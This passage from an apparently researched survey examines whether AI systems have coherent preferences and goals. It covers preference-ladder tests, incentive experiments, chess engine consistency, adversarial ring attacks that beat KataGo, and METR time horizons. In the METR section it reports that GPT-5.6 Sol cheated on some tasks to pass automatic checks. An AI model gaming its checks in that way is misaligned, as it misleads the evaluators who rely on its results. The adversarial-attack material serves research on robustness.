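The 59.5% conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to. Each curve has six steps, so if every step were equally likely to fall, each would fall about 8% of the time. Neighboring rungs are also close in value by design, while the options in most of the 2025 study's random triples were not.

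Many falls do not make the model's preferences circular, either. If the model chooses one rung over the alligator 95% of the time and the next rung over the alligator 90% of the time, it prefers both rungs to the alligator. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted even allows such a fall if the model's valuation of the higher rung varies more.

### How many falls come from chance?

With only twenty answers per rung, a coherent model could fail by chance. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a coherent curve, with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a model's true rates and its answers were independent, the measured curve would drop at some point about 60% of the time. A decisive model could fail even more often. If it firmly preferred the top three rungs to the rival, and the rival to the other four, but gave the wrong answer at random 5% of the time,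 only about 6% of its curves would pass.

The answers weren't independent, though. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero, so ten repetitions of a prompt mostly produced the same reply, and win rates were usually near 0% or 100%. Chance therefore probably explains far fewer falls than those calculations imply. The remaining falls look more like sensitivity to wording, since each rung is a different sentence and a model can respond to a particular sentence consistently but arbitrarily. Ajayi and colleagues describe a way to estimate the effect of chance by resampling the answers, but they report no results from it.

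Their measure can also be too lenient. It passes any curve that never falls, including a flat one, so a model that always chose the alligator, however happy the human, would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate in the table but the smallest share of curves with an upward trend, and its average curve is nearly flat. For all six models, turning on reasoning reduced the share of curves with a trend. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models choosing the same option more consistently, whichever rung they see.

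The team's less strict measures show that models do respond to the ladders. The closest steadily rising or falling line to each curve explained about 93% of the variation on average. The team also fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs, based on the rung's position and the rival's identity, and used it to predict the model's choices on the rest. Given one answer that favored the ladder and one that favored the rival, the formula distinguished them 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when the team shuffled the rungs. The predictions were more accurate with reasoning on than off for all six models, which supports a real benefit from reasoning.

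Failures were more common on some subjects than others. Without reasoning, curves passed 68% of the time on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from, and that noise alone would have spread failures evenly across subjects. But noise is greatest where a model is close to indifferent, so it could also produce uneven failures. The pass rates for religion and personal freedom also rest on only one and three ladders, respectively.

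### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might have no influence on how a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models chose between saving lives from different religions, nationalities and animal species, and between political policies. The fitted scales predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model on every subject.

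They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who didn't know which outcome the prompt had promised, compared the two pieces of writing in both orders.

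If the rankings worked like human desires, the models should have written better for the outcomes they preferred. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger difference in utility between the outcomes didn't help, and neither did reasoning on the one task where Zhou and Ackerman tried it. The models wrote no better when promised that 1,000 human lives would be saved than when promised nothing.

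The judges could detect better work when there was some:

| What the prompt changed | Entries compared | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | the model's preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Effort | a plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| Role | "world-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harm | a harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

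In the last row, the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, perhaps because developers train them not to assist with harm. This suggests that the lack of an effect in the first row isn't just because models ignore what happens after the competition.

A model can try equally hard for every good cause and still have coherent preferences, just as a translator who works as carefully for a small charity as for a large one may still prefer the large one. So the experiment doesn't refute the fitted scales, which describe choices between outcomes. But it undermines the inference that a model with such a scale is pursuing its favorite outcomes, so goal coherence needs its own tests. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused, so rankings may influence decisions without affecting effort.

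### Size, reasoning and post-training

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, while Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Both results could be right. The models in the 2025 study scored between about 50% and 90% on MMLU, and the weakest may have struggled to understand some of the outcomes. Once a model understands the question, making it larger may add little coherence. The ladder test is also harder, and it covers few families of models.

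Ajayi and colleagues suggest that smaller models may gain consistency from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, but they didn't test this. Larger models seem better at comparing two rungs directly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning was right 99.4% of the time, and Ministral 3B 90.8%. But larger models aren't reliably better at keeping those judgments consistent when a third option is added.

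Reasoning had a larger effect, at least for the GPT-5.4 family, where it raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full model. Nano with reasoning passed more often than the larger two without it. The effect was small for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid passed less often with reasoning. Together with the drop in exchange rates, this suggests that a model's first answer often differs from the one it would give after reasoning, though reasoning doesn't always make its answers more consistent.

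Post-training probably matters even more. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, had the lowest score, 10.1%. The finished GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5% without reasoning. MINT takes this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and that post-training selects among them. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the team scored the base model from the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, which can reveal tiny falls in probability that repeated answers at zero temperature would hide.

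Developers can also deliberately change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices made by a citizens' assembly whose simulated members were based on US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a similar experiment in which the same model learned a chosen attitude to investment risk.

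These experiments suggest another explanation for the orderly rankings. The models may have learned a mostly consistent ranking from human writing, and post-training may then have changed it. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' rankings of outcomes become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect the cause is overlapping training data. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders as a training signal for more coherent agents. This would directly penalize cyclic preferences, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but a model might learn to be consistent on ladders without becoming consistent elsewhere.

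## Consistency in game-playing systems and long-running agents

Developers who penalize inconsistent answers may get a model that is consistent only on the kinds of question they thought to include. Board games are the best place to test this worry, because a game has a clear winner and the strongest programs have had enormous amounts of training and play far better than people. If heavy optimization removes harmful flaws that people can see, these programs should have hardly any of them.

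### One chess position, two ratings

Nobody can directly check a superhuman chess engine's judgment of a hard position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) therefore compared an engine's ratings of pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the two ratings differ, at least one is wrong. The researchers mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

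| How the second position relates to the first | Positions tested | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same board, rotated or reflected (no pawns) | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Follows from the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Follows from the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swap places | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

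The first test excluded pawns and castling because they are the only reasons turning the board matters. Large disagreements were rare, but some were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions that maximized the disagreement found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Stockfish, a leading engine that works differently, also failed every kind of check at least occasionally.

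These results fit the prediction that optimization reduces inconsistencies but does not quite eliminate them. A flaw that appears in one position in several thousand rarely decides a game, so training does little to remove it. Go programs, however, have a flaw that does decide games.

### The ring that beats Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself. The attacker's training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own. The attacker had access to KataGo's response to any position but not to its internal workings.

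The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about when to pass completely stopped this attack. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

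This attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the ring against several other leading programs.

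For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone head start, apparently by ordinary play. PC Gamer reported the result as a first in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

### Training the weakness away

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first) from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker began to win again with a slightly different ring.

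Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two stronger defenses. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table gives the attackers' results. Its third column is the number of "visits", roughly how many positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

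| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on some rings | original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on some rings | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
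| KataGo after nine rounds | final round's | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of its games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

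But each defense worked mainly against the rings it was trained on. The rings in later attacks differ in size, position and contents. People hardly notice these differences, and a beginner who has had the trick explained can defend against all of them, whereas KataGo did not learn the general idea even from a great many examples.

The weakness may well persist. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving them nine stones. His remark is not a test. KataGo moved to stronger transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and *Transformers Are Here*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to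 have published a test of the ring strategy on the new networks. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that changing the design alone will not fix the problem.

### What kind of flaw this is

Wang and colleagues point out that their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is a circle in who beats whom, as in rock-paper-scissors, rather than a circle of preferences like the taxi passenger's. KataGo always ranks a win above a loss. It is mistaken about which moves lead to a win, and an agent can make that mistake while obeying every axiom of expected utility theory.

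The chess failures are closer to a framing effect, because the engine gives two different ratings to the same situation. But the engine has the same aim in both positions and only its estimate of the outcome changes, whereas the students who read about 600 lives already had all the facts about the outcomes.

So neither game provides an example of Allais's or Ellsberg's pattern in a highly trained system. The Go results bear on a different premise of the argument, that strong optimization removes losses that people can see. KataGo is superhuman at Go, but an amateur can predict that it will misjudge a large ring and so lose a game it was trained to win. Yudkowsky expected that people would be unable to foresee such a large, simple flaw in a sufficiently optimized system.

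Wu explained in the discussion under *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well, while ordinary fights are common and self-play explores them thoroughly. He added that there are a vast number of different ring fights, so an attacker will find one or two flaws among many and settle on those. Self-play may also hide the problem, because an opponent with the same blind spot never punishes the mistake, and training then doesn't correct it.

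That explains how the flaw arose, much as Omohundro explained why a bird attacked its reflection in his car bumper. The self-improving AI he imagined would search its own design for such flaws. KataGo cannot do this, because its network stays fixed while it plays and it lacks the general understanding needed to read an explanation of the trick. A more general system might be able to avoid the ring trick after being told about it once.

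The nine-round experiment is a crude version of the search Omohundro had in mind, with a separate program looking for the weaknesses. Training eliminated every attack that program found, but a new attacker still succeeded. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually prevent this. For now, the evidence supports a limited form of the optimization premise, in which training removes the losses a system actually suffers, and removes others only as far as it generalizes.

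Fluri and colleagues found weak evidence of the same limit in language models. They told GPT-4, when forecasting an event, to write the opposite question first and then answer both. The share of forecasts that badly contradicted the forecast for the opposite question fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share that changed badly when the question was reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise was about five questions out of 104, so it shows at most that the improvement did not extend to reworded questions.

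### Coherent choices from bad estimates

Wrong estimates can also lead a system whose choices are consistent to make bad decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each language model nine contracts in a row, each to write a piece of Python code. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1, and the model could see its earlier contracts and their results.

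Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model in the original group could solve or that none could, and mixed them so that each contract was equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable. A model that accepted every contract would therefore make nothing on average, the same as one that declined every contract. A model that knew its own abilities perfectly would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 over the nine. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

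Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts, about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It was hardly any better at telling which tasks it could do, so most of the gain came from turning down more work.

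To find out whether the choices fitted expected utility theory, the researchers grouped the offers by how much profit the model had made so far. Within each group they looked for a threshold, a stated chance of success above which the model accepted and below which it declined. For all the models, one threshold per group predicted nearly every decision. At the threshold p the model should be indifferent, so its utility for profit, u(w), has to satisfy

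p·u(w+1) + (1−p)·u(w−1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts a bet only when it puts its chances of winning above 60%. At 60% it is indifferent, so setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0. Then u(−1) = −1.5, which means losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much as gaining one. Repeating this step gives the utility of every other profit level. The resulting functions always rose with profit, as a sensible agent's should, and all the models were risk-averse.

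The second part of this test is almost impossible to fail, because rearranging the equation shows that any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce a utility function that rises with profit. A model could fail the first part, but it is easy to pass because the model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision in the same reply. A model that accepted nearly every contract would also pass it almost automatically. The evidence therefore shows that the models' decisions followed from their stated estimates, but not that they fully agreed with the theory.

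The fitted preferences are also odd. If a threshold of 60% held at every level of profit, each extra dollar would add only two thirds as much utility as the one before. Such an agent would refuse a coin toss between losing $2 and winning any sum, however large. Rabin identified the same problem in people who are cautious about small bets, and such preferences do not violate the axioms.

Still, the experiment separates knowledge from preference coherence, two things that the argument from exploitation tends to conflate. A client who knew which tasks a model fails could offer it only those tasks and collect a dollar each time, and the model could accept every offer without violating any axiom. Protecting it would take better estimates, which depend on knowledge, not coherence.

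Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in this experiment, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. In a separate test on 499 software repairs, where some models used extended reasoning, they asked the models to re-estimate their chances after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and an agent that does this is likely to persist with a failing plan. Reasoning models were no better calibrated than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

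### How long a task an agent can finish

Agents now finish long pieces of work despite such errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long these can be in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then has agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled person if the agent is expected to succeed at it half the time.

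On METR's current set of tasks, GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The same model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, was about an hour.

The newest models have nearly outgrown the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that few of the tasks were still too hard for the latest generation, and only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes what happened in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. The result depended on how METR scored those runs:

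| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | about 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Long horizons are evidence that agents can stay on task. If a single uncorrected lapse ruins a 500-step task, an agent that finishes it half the time must either have less than about a 0.14% chance of a lapse at each step or be able to notice its lapses and recover. An agent that often drifted to unrelated topics would not finish a 14-hour task. The growth in horizons therefore counts against the strongest reading of the hot mess theory, in which agents drift off task as they become more capable.

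But the horizon is a poor guide to how consistent the remaining failures are. An agent with a 50% success rate might complete the same half of the tasks every time, or complete each task on half its attempts. Error-incoherence, which Hägele and colleagues found rises with the length of reasoning, would be low in the first case and high in the second.

A long horizon also does not show that an agent has one lasting goal. METR supplies a new goal with each task, and the run ends when the task does, so an agent that completes 200 tasks has pursued 200 goals in turn. The cheating also makes it unclear what the agent was pursuing within a single task. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if the goal was to do the work as intended, and more than 270 hours if the goal was to pass the automatic check.

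### Measuring goal-directedness

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure goal-directedness separately from ability, defining it as how far a model uses its abilities toward the goal it has been given. Success on a task is a poor measure of this, since a model may fail from lack of ability or lack of effort. The researchers first test a model's abilities on subtasks, then compare its result on the whole task with what those abilities should have produced.

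For example, suppose an agent has to find the tallest of several blocks with an unreliable ruler. The subtasks show that it can measure repeatedly and take an average, which would let it pick the right block 90% of the time. If it measures each block only once and is right 60% of the time, it is not fully using its ability. A weaker agent that cannot average and also scores 60% may be doing all it can, in which case it is the more goal-directed of the two.

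A measure like this can detect an agent that stops short, but it does not identify the agent's goal. An agent trained in buildings where the exit is always on the north side may simply walk north, which would look the same as seeking the exit until the exit was moved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by altering the agent's surroundings and setting tasks with several goals. It also examines the model's internal activity, which could show whether the model represents the goal.

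Both methods start from a goal the researchers chose. To find a lasting goal of an agent's own, researchers would have to look for the same aim in unrelated tasks where nobody had asked for it. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions came closer to this, because the instructions never told the models to want the prizes. The models wrote no better for the prizes they preferred.
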